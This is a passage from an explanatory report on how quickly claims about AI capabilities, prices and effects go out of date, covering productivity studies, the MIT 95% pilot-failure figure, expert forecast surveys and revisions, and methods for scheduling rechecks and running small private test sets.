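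If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code, output rises by at most 26%. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows why a much better coding model might hardly affect the number of releases.

Iacono expects this kind of finding about institutions to age slowly, and some evidence already suggests that it does. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%. The more capable agents that followed raised pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The percentages changed between the two generations of tools, but both times releases rose less than commits or pull requests did.

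This finding may not last. The company that He and colleagues studied was already handing review to AI, and a tool that could also test and release software reliably would remove more of the human stages. A recheck would therefore need to cover which stages people still do, as well as which model writes the code. The evidence on whether new models matter is mixed. Demirer and colleagues found that the effects tracked major model launches, while He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after three such launches. The second result is weak because, after the last launch, only 36 developers still worked without AI and could serve as a comparison.

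Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months was no higher than before. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study covers mostly public code and consumer apps, so it can't show whether companies gain more from the software they write for themselves.

### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

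On 18 August 2025, Estrada reported in Fortune (*MIT report*, 2025) that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported in another article that investors had taken *The GenAI Divide* as a verdict on AI as a whole, which wasn't exactly what the report had found.

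Challapally and colleagues did their research between January and June 2025. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these is a random sample of companies. The 95% comes from a chart about AI tools built for a specific task, which 60% of organisations had investigated, 20% had piloted and 5% had successfully implemented. The other 95% therefore break down as follows:

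| What the organisation had done | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Never investigated such a tool | 40% |
| Investigated one but not run a pilot | 40% |
| Run a pilot without successful implementation so far | 15% |

Only the 20% of organisations that had run a pilot could have had one fail. A quarter of them had succeeded, so the failure rate was at most 75%. Some of the other pilots may still have been running, since large companies typically took nine months or more to get from pilot to full use. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with half the organisations having piloted one and 40% having implemented one.

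The definition of success was also strict and subjective. A tool counted as successful if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. As BigDATAwire objected, this treats a pilot with modest benefits as a failure. Fortune's headline caused some of the confusion, but the report also uses the 5% figure inconsistently. Its summary says that 95% of organisations get "zero return" and that 5% of pilots earn millions, neither of which follows from the chart.

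The report doesn't give the number of organisations behind each bar. If it was the 52 organisations from the interviews, about ten had run a pilot and three had succeeded. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

Another 2025 study, ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption*, gives a different figure, partly because the figure counts projects instead of organisations and measures only whether they reached full use. The study found that 31% of the AI projects it covered had reached full production, twice the share in ISG's 2024 study, though only one in four was achieving the expected return on growth. ISG also concluded that AI was cutting costs and raising productivity less than companies had expected.

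These results support the view that many company AI projects disappointed the people who paid for them. But ISG didn't repeat MIT's measurement, and both studies predate the agents that companies bought in 2026. Ramp's records show that more firms pay for AI now than in 2025, but not whether it was worth the price.

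## Measuring how fast expert beliefs about AI change

Executives judged for themselves whether their AI pilots had succeeded, and programmers in surveys guessed how much faster they had become. When there is no test result or company record, readers often rely on expert opinion, which can also go out of date.

Experts have beliefs about what AI can do now and forecasts of what it will do later. To measure how fast either changes, researchers need answers to the same question from two different dates. Suppose a radiologist says that AI can't read a certain kind of scan. Anyone with access to the best current model can test that now. If the radiologist says that AI won't manage it before 2035, nobody can test that yet, but researchers can compare it with an earlier forecast. If the radiologist's date a year ago was 2045, the forecast has moved ten years in one year, though this doesn't show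 which date was better.

### Beliefs about what AI can do now

Most of the research covers forecasts, and much less covers what professionals think current models can do. A direct study would ask professionals how a named model, in a stated configuration, would do on particular tasks, and then run the model on those tasks. METR's 2025 trial came close. Its programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, but the trial had only 16 participants and measured their beliefs about their own productivity.

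Large surveys of AI researchers give an indirect hint of how outdated their beliefs are. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year. The list kept every task from a 2016 survey, such as writing a good high-school history essay or simple Python code, whether or not AI could already do it. A researcher who put such a task years in the future may have been unaware of what models could already do, or may have applied a stricter standard. We can't tell which from the answers, so they are a poor measure of how outdated researchers' beliefs were.

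### What the researcher surveys measured

The surveys are better evidence on forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the summer of 2022, answers from 738 researchers put a 50% chance on this happening by 2060. Fourteen months later, after the launch of ChatGPT, the date was 2047, which is 13 years sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, it had moved by only one year.

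Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability that this would happen by then. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average passes 50% in 2047, which is different from half of the researchers expecting this to happen by 2047, as news reports often put it.

They also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, the answers to the two questions should be similar, but they were about 70 years apart.

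| Date with a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and that order may have made people think of more obstacles.

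The form of the question also affected the answers. Half of the researchers gave probabilities for specified years, and the other half gave years for specified probabilities. In 2023, for the question about every task, the first group's 50% date was 34 years away and the second group's was 17 years away.

These framing effects don't explain the shift, because the researchers received nearly identical questions in both years. Even the more cautious group's figure of 34 years in 2023 is less than the combined figure of 37 years in 2022. But the dates aren't settled beliefs, because researchers' answers depend on how the question is framed. A writer could therefore accurately report that expectations moved by 13 years or by 48.

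Expectations about nearer events moved far less. Forecast dates for the 32 tasks on both lists moved one year earlier on average, though 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 tasks that researchers had also dated in 2016, 15 had since moved later. Other opinions hardly changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave about an even chance that AI research done by AI would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

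Processing the answers adds more uncertainty. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement calls. Published figures for the 2016 survey differ, with Grace and colleagues giving 2061 and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) giving 2058.

*Forecasting AI Progress* also has answers from the same people at two dates, which the other surveys lack. Researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076, which now looks like the wrong direction. Those first contacted in 2019 gave 2060, close to the 2016 result, so their answers alone would have suggested that opinion was stable. Most surveys ask a fresh group each time, and their averages can stay steady even when individuals change their minds.

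About 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. AI Impacts, which runs the surveys, defends this rate in its *FAQ* as normal for such a large mailing. People who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect advanced AI sooner, so a fully representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. AI Impacts recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

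*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, describes an older suspicion that experts always place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The evidence for this suspicion is a small dataset, and these surveys don't fit that pattern well. The forecast date was 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

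### Forecasts that have met their answers

A forecast for 2047 can't be scored for decades, so the Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts about nearer and more specific events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) describes monthly forecasts from 339 people in industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected that by 2030 AI would assist with 18% of US working hours, about four times the level when the forecast was made, and use 7% of US electricity, about seven times the level then.

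The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In October 2026, he compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting political events.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
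| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

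Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, even though Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less.

The largest surprise was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024, and more than 1,000 answered. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. The survey's example was a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. An OpenAI model solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

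Scoring a probability is harder than scoring a date. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The event happened, so in one sense the panel was right. If the 60% is spread evenly over the 15 years, however, the chance for any one year is

1 − 0.4^(1/15) ≈ 6%.

Most experts would probably have been surprised to see it within a year. They also disagreed widely. In a 2025 survey that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites, a quarter of experts put the chance of it happening by 2040 at about 81% or higher, and another quarter put the chance at about 30% or lower.

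Todd's comparison is a limited measure of experts in general, since Todd chose which forecasts to include and several concern mathematics and programming, where models have improved fastest. The misses also aren't independent, because a single acceleration in AI progress could have caused most of them.

Scoring forecasts for the end of 2026 in October rather than January also makes underestimates look more common. A forecast can be shown to be too low as soon as AI passes it, but it can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of the year may yet turn out too high. Early scoring can't account for misses as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it makes the conclusion that "almost everyone underestimated it" less certain than the table suggests.

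### How Cotra's forecast aged in seven weeks

Ajeya Cotra published both a forecast and her reasons for revising it, so readers can trace what changed her mind, which surveys taken a year apart can't show.

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks by the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. From 2019 to 2025, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year, and two doublings would give

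5 hours × 2 × 2 = 20 hours.

Growth might have sped up recently, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with a 20% chance of a figure below 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above 40.

In February, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Only one more doubling in the next ten months would be needed to reach the January forecast of 24 hours. If the horizon doubled every 131 days or every 89 days, the two rates METR has published, it would reach between 60 and 125 hours in that time. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too low and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

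Cotra knew that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, and the lowest of METR's later figures was only slightly above Cotra's starting point for Opus 4.5. But Cotra also had evidence from outside METR's tests, including agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months.

The January median was too low. The time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is around 40 hours, at the upper edge of Cotra's January range and less than half of the March guess. Newer models have come out since, so the March guess could still be right. So far, the revision seems to have been in the right direction but possibly too large.

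Cotra's view on a more consequential question barely changed. In January, Cotra had given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without humans by the end of 2026, which other forecasters thought was a bit high. Cotra wrote in the full post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, that 10% seemed about right again. Cotra thought models were still worse than people at research judgement and creativity, but no longer saw a solid trend that would rule out full automation by then.

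### From 2029 to 2027 in nine months

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has revised its views even more often. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In later posts, the group has checked its forecasts against new data and revised them repeatedly.

| Post | View |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is 2029 |
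| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 |

The first two rows are about the point when an AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The last two are about a harder milestone, when a company would prefer AI systems doing research without humans to the best human researchers working without AI.

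*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change partly to new models doing better than expected and partly to a change in METR's task set, which made past progress look faster. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon needed to fully automate coding from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. The 18-month revision therefore reflects changes in measurement and in the assumed threshold, as well as news about AI.

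In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added methods based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, but its dates hardly changed. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates by about a year or more, mainly because of METR's uncertain estimates of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. The later update also warned of possible errors because it was published quickly. Anyone citing the forecast should include the month, because the August version would already mislead readers.

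### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer estimate

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes a similar change over three months. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By 13 November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

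Patel cites METR's review of Anthropic and figures from the developers, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Progress in mathematics also had a large influence. In 2023, models made mistakes adding four-digit numbers. In 2025, one reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026, one solved a Millennium Prize Problem in 88 hours.

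The argument depends on whether AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are good at. Toby Ord objects that models can now prove theorems but have shown little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand concepts, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that work better. A model that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be very useful to them, even if it never produced a new theory.

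Two weeks later, Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI progress will speed itself up enough to produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

These dates refer to different events, so the ten years between Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 don't show how much they disagree. Erdil and Kokotajlo thought the difference between their probabilities was not huge. Erdil's date is the later one in this debate, but it is still seven years before the researchers' 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task, and 76 years before their 2116 for every occupation.

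Patel and Erdil are two people with public platforms, so their opinions can't show how much the average researcher's views have changed. A new survey could, but only if it repeated the 2023 questions.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. In a separate survey, forecasters expected 88% by the end of 2025, but the best model scored 81%. Faulty grading on the benchmark may have lowered scores, so the forecasters could have overestimated the models' abilities by less than these gaps suggest.

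Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to 75% when more data came in. The speed-up that AI gives programmers at AI companies was among the quantities that lagged, mainly because the forecast started from an estimate of AI's help in early 2025 that they later judged too high.

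Company leaders were also too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Todd suggests that readers should have expected whatever leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, finding that only one of five settled predictions had come true by September 2026. The four misses were that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that it would make radiologists obsolete.

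The two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they use different standards. In the ledger, a prediction is a miss if it hasn't come true by its deadline, while Todd considers how late it came true. The ledger's five predictions are also too few for a success rate, and because they were the loudest ones, they are unlikely to be typical.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to replace radiologists by about 2021. His prediction was off by more than a few months, and Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted the mistake. Bolt concludes that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, which is too much to infer from one occupation. But the case shows that a forecast about employment can fail even when AI gets much better at the tasks involved, because hospitals, regulators and patients also affect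 the outcome.

The evidence only partly supports the idea that experts consistently underestimate AI's abilities and overestimate its use. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so they weren't too optimistic about the economy. They underestimated revenue, which depends on people using AI. Forecasters also overestimated AI's performance on SWE-bench Verified, which is a test of ability.

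### Why experts fall behind

A common explanation is that people judge AI by the last time it failed them. A reader of Patel's essay who uses AI at work every day objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that models' limited ability to learn makes them less productive, and thinks it naive to expect current models to automate all office work. The reader's account may therefore be accurate, but it doesn't settle how soon AI will automate AI research.

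Bad experiences probably put some people off AI, especially those who tried a free chatbot once and gave up. But experience can also make people too optimistic. METR's programmers still overestimated AI's benefit after using it for months, and some Anthropic staff guessed a twelvefold speed-up where METR found a twofold one. Working closely with the newest models doesn't seem to be enough to correct people's beliefs.

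Reliance on old papers is another plausible cause, since the newest model in a typical paper is more than a year old at publication. It would affect academics more than people who work with unreleased models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier developers. Reliance on old papers could explain that difference, but people who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to join those companies. It can't explain the best-documented errors, because Todd and Cotra were following the latest results.

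There is better evidence that experts extend trends in the wrong way. Todd admits to having read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. On the S-shaped curve behind ECI, the distance between two scores is the difference in

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)).

On this scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is a change of 0.71 and a rise from 10% to 20% is a change of 0.81, but a rise from 10% to 12% is a change of only 0.20. If someone sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time, their forecasts will therefore soon be far too low.

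Forecasters made a second mistake besides using a straight line, which was to give too little weight to the faster progress since 2024. In early 2025, nobody could be sure it would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old rate and the new one, and Cotra stayed close to the long-run trend. This was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster rate continued. Todd says that correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 made later forecasts more accurate. The same correction wouldn't have helped with SWE-bench Verified, where progress was slower than forecasters expected.

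AI's uneven abilities make this harder, because an expert who sees a model fail at one task may assume it will fail at others that seem similar. Todd's low estimate of AI's chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem came partly from expecting a wide gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In mathematics, that gap turned out to be small. The errors in Todd's comparison fit this explanation, since forecasters were much further off on mathematics than on the share of work tasks done with AI.

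A success can also seem more general than it is. The agents that Owen and Bye tested fell far short of human researchers at inventing a training technique. Patel expects AI to take over this kind of work next, but Owen and Bye's early result is a reason to be cautious about inferring progress in it from progress in mathematics.

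## Deciding when to recheck a claim, and how

A rough estimate of how soon a claim could go out of date is enough to schedule a recheck, even though forecasts about AI have often been wrong by years. The procedure is to classify the claim, estimate how long it will stay accurate, choose a date and some events that will trigger a recheck, recheck the claim, and record the result.

Sorting claims into Iacono's four types is a good first step, because only capability scores and prices change steadily enough to calculate when to recheck them. For claims about product behaviour, error patterns and effects on people, the timing depends more on events that trigger a recheck.

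### Estimating the remaining life

The calculation is

remaining life = margin before the claim fails ÷ pace of change.

For a benchmark, the margin is the number of ECI points between the best model's current score and the score at which the claim becomes false. In Epoch AI's two example benchmarks, going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 points on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) and 35 points on WeirdML (slope 0.08). At 14 points a year, that is 11 months for ARC-AGI and two and a half years for WeirdML.

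The same method works for a private test. Suppose a housing charity tries out AI on letters from tenants. The best public model, with an ECI of 174, writes an acceptable reply to 60% of the test letters, and an older model with an ECI of 164 managed 40%. The charity would start using AI at 80%, so for now it claims that AI isn't good enough for its letters. The two scores give the slope of the test:

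slope = [ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.4/0.6)] ÷ (174 − 164) ≈ 0.081.

The margin is then

[ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.6/0.4)] ÷ 0.081 ≈ 12 points,

and 12 points at 14 a year is about ten months. The table shows how the answer changes with the pace.

| Claim fails when the best score rises | Margin (ECI points) | At 7 points a year | At 14 points a year | At 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80%, slope 0.21 | 13 | 23 months | 11 months | 6 months |
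| From 20% to 80%, slope 0.08 | 35 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 15 months |
| From 60% to 80%, the charity's letters | 12 | 21 months | 10 months | 5 months |

A sensible time to recheck a claim is halfway through its estimated life, in case the pace doubles. For the charity, that is five months from now. The slope is also uncertain. If the charity tested each model on 60 letters, the true slope could easily be half or nearly twice the estimate.

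The frontier also rises in steps. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models is based on 13 releases in about two years that each took the lead, so a new model took the lead about every two months and raised the top score by about two points on average. A claim with a margin of two points or less could fail with the next release, whatever the calculation gives.

For a fixed-capability price, the useful number is how far the quoted price has drifted:

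overstatement = (yearly fall in price)^(age in years).

The newest model in a typical paper is 474 days (1.3 years) old at publication. If prices fall 5-fold a year, a price from that model's release is about 8 times too high by then (5^1.3 ≈ 8). If they fall 10-fold a year, it is about 20 times too high. A year after publication, the price is too high by another factor of 5 to 10.

These corrections depend heavily on the pace. At half the pace on a logarithmic scale, the overstatement is only 3- to 4.5-fold, and at double the pace it is 65- to 400-fold. The formula is therefore good for deciding whether to look up a new price but bad for estimating it. It also applies only if the old price was the lowest available for that performance at the time. A named model's list price stays the same until its provider changes it.

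A price should be rechecked once it could be wrong by enough to change a decision. If a factor of two would change the decision, that happens after about five months when prices fall 5-fold a year, and after less than four months when they fall 10-fold. At the 1.7-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the least demanding level of performance, it takes 16 months.

### When the calculation fails

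A sudden jump can use up the whole margin at once, as a jump in FrontierMath scores did with Todd's forecast. Jumps are most likely in skills that developers are training models for, so claims about mathematics and programming should have earlier recheck dates than the formula gives.

You can't calculate a margin from a score of 0%, because the curve never quite reaches zero. The best model could be one point or fifty points away from its first success. Claims that AI can't do something often rest on a score like this, and the only reliable way to monitor them is to try the task again after each major release.

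On a nearly saturated test, the formula can give a short lifetime for a claim that will never become false. If faulty grading limits scores to 92%, "no model scores above 95%" will remain true however capable models become. The right response is to repair or replace the test.

The formula also fails for claims about people. Demirer and colleagues found that software releases rose much less than the amount of code, because people still had to review and test it. ECI points don't measure changes in a company's review process. It makes more sense to recheck such claims when a new study or survey appears, and otherwise once a year.

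### Events that should trigger a recheck

A date in the calendar can't anticipate a price cut next week. The events below should prompt a check whatever the date.

| Event | Claims to recheck | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A successor to the model named in the claim | Capability, rankings, cost per task | GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's flagship in November 2026 |
| Withdrawal of a model | Availability, and any result that may need repeating | OpenAI will shut down its GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January 2027 |
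| A new price or the end of a discount | All costs | OpenAI's Ultrafast rate doubles on 1 March 2027 |
| A new tool, default setting or reasoning mode | Behaviour of products, reported failures | A chatbot gains web search |
| A changed test, grader or survey question | Trends and comparisons over time | METR's new task set in January 2026 |
| A correction or new version of the source | Anything based on the old version | The September 2026 version of *Frontier Lag* |

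Some of these events have known dates and can go in the calendar. The others need narrow definitions, or they will happen too often to be useful as triggers. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists the models that the main developers were offering that autumn, and at least five of them had come out in September. A trigger such as "any new model" would therefore go off more than once a week. "A successor to the tested model" or "a new leader on the index" is more practical.

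According to the same list, DeepSeek's service name "deepseek-v4-pro" pointed to a snapshot dated 13 August. Nothing in the name showed this, so someone tracking only names would miss the change.

A few primary sources are enough to catch most triggers.

| Source | What to look for | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' model, price and retirement pages | Model names, prices, cutoffs, shutdown dates | Monthly, and on the day of publication |
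| Epoch AI's index and trends pages | The leading model and the pace | Monthly |
| METR's time horizon page | Task lengths, changes to the task set | Every three months, and after a new leader |
| Census Bureau and Ramp | Business use of AI | Every three months |
| Stanford HAI's *AI Index* and the IEA's reports | Long series on infrastructure and energy | Yearly, in April |

OpenAI gave three months' notice before shutting down GPT-4o, so someone who reads its retirement page twice a year could miss a shutdown. Daily news is less useful than such pages for checking claims, but it can be the first sign that a page has changed.

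The recheck begins with a search for a newer result on the same test. If there is none, somebody has to run the test again. The record should include the date, the exact snapshot, the configuration, the result, the date of the next recheck, and the model name that the server returned, which Facchini's first logs lacked. New results shouldn't overwrite the old ones, which are needed to estimate the pace of change next time.

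### Keeping a small private test set

A private test consists of real tasks from the user's own work that have never been online. It avoids most of the contamination problem and measures how well a model does the work the user needs done, as Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work did. A few dozen well-chosen tasks can be enough.

The most informative tasks are those the current model gets right about half the time. On the curve behind ECI, the information in one task is proportional to p(1 − p), where *p* is the model's chance of success. That is 0.25 for an even chance and 0.09 for a 90% chance, so almost three easy tasks are needed to match the information in one well-matched task. The drawback, as *a benchmark is a sensor* points out, is that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to models near that level. Spreading the difficulty widens the range but leaves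 few questions at each level, which makes the results noisier. The charity could choose about 40 letters of medium difficulty and 20 harder ones, so that the test is still useful next year.

The charity should decide what makes an answer acceptable before it reads any, and keep to that standard. It should also keep the answer format the same, because the format can affect the answers. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, required most answers to end with a fixed line so that software could grade them. In a check, this requirement alone cut one model's rate of endorsing false claims by 17.5 percentage points.

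If an AI model does the grading, testers should also record its snapshot and have a person check a sample of its grades. Walters and colleagues let their AI grader pass an answer's citations, but a human had to assign or confirm every failure that needed judgement, which is practical for 60 letters.

Correct answers can also go out of date. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, examined annotation errors in questions from three existing test sets. In 76% of those errors, the right answer had changed since it was recorded. *When Benchmarks Age* found outdated answers in a considerable portion of five popular factual benchmarks. A charity whose letters depend on housing law should therefore check its answer key before each retest, because an outdated key will cause up-to-date replies to be marked wrong.

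### Telling a real change from noise

The same model can score differently on a second run. Suppose a model always handles 26 of the 60 letters well, always fails on 14 and has an even chance on the other 20. Its average score is 60%, but two runs can easily differ by 10 percentage points with no change in the model. If the charity runs every letter five times and averages the results, a difference of more than about 5 points between two averages would be unusual.

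Repeated runs can't make up for having too few letters, however. To learn whether a new model is better at such letters in general, the charity needs enough different ones. If both models answer the same letters once,

letters needed ≈ 7.84 × (share newly right + share newly wrong) ÷ (improvement)².

The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Suppose the new model corrects the old one's mistakes on 25% of all the letters but makes new mistakes on another 5%. The results then differ on 30% of the letters and the improvement is 20 points, so the charity needs 7.84 × 0.30 ÷ 0.2² ≈ 60 letters. The table also gives the number needed if each model is tested on different letters.

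| Improvement to detect | Letters needed, same for both models | Letters needed per model, different letters |
|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 80% | 60 | 80 |
| From 60% to 70% | 160 | 350 |
| From 60% to 65% | 470 | 1,470 |

Sixty letters are enough for the charity's decision but not for choosing between two models that are 5 points apart. Testing both models on the same letters saves a lot of work, especially when the difference between the models is small.

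Only the letters on which the models differ matter to the comparison. If the new model gets 12 letters right that the old one got wrong, and 3 wrong that the old one got right, its score rises from 60% to 75%. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. If the split is 7 to 3, the score rises to 67%, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

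Retesting only the old failures after a major release is a quick first check, but it overstates the new model's improvement. The charity's current model fails about 24 letters in a run and would pass about 5 of them by luck on a second attempt, so passing 5 is not evidence that a new model is better. If it passes 15, it is worth running the whole set, including the old successes, because a new model can also lose abilities the old one had.

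### Why an AI model is a poor source on the state of AI

A chatbot's answer about which model is best or what it costs can be out of date, so it can't replace these checks. Opper, a company that provides access to AI models, had 2026 models list the newest models they could name. Claude Fable 5 named GPT-5.1, from November 2025, as OpenAI's latest. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol named GPT-4o, from May 2024. This was one informal demonstration, but the cause is well understood.

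A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. The cutoff always comes before the release, so a model usually can't know about its own launch. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its main models. Without a web search, those models can't know about GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

A model's knowledge can also become less extensive before its training data ends. Anthropic's *Models overview* distinguishes a training data cutoff from an earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. An older version of the page puts these dates five months apart for two models.

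*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured models' cutoffs by testing them with questions about the news. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers were hard to predict in advance, about seven for each week. The same language model scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct ones, and an algorithm looked for dates at which the tested model's average score suddenly fell. The last two rows come from the project's later leaderboard.

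| Model | Cutoff declared by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Sudden falls detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | – | December 2024 |
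| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | – | August 2022, January 2025 |

The models' statements about their training cutoffs were the least reliable. One reason may be the hidden instructions that developers give them. A user on OpenAI's forum complained, in *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, that GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff because its instructions contained that date. Another user got it to report news from as late as June 2025 without a search.

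Developers' declared cutoff dates are better, but a model may know little about the months just before them. On the leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.50 on events from December 2024, 0.62 on events from February 2025 and zero on events from June 2025, two months before its declared cutoff. Some of this decline may be caution, because models were instructed to write "I don't know" when unsure, which scores zero. Recent events are also harder to learn because less has been written about them.

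A stated cutoff can also be too early, which matters when testing whether a model can predict events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, and recommends using the release date as the firm upper limit on how recent that information could be.

### Older facts in the training data

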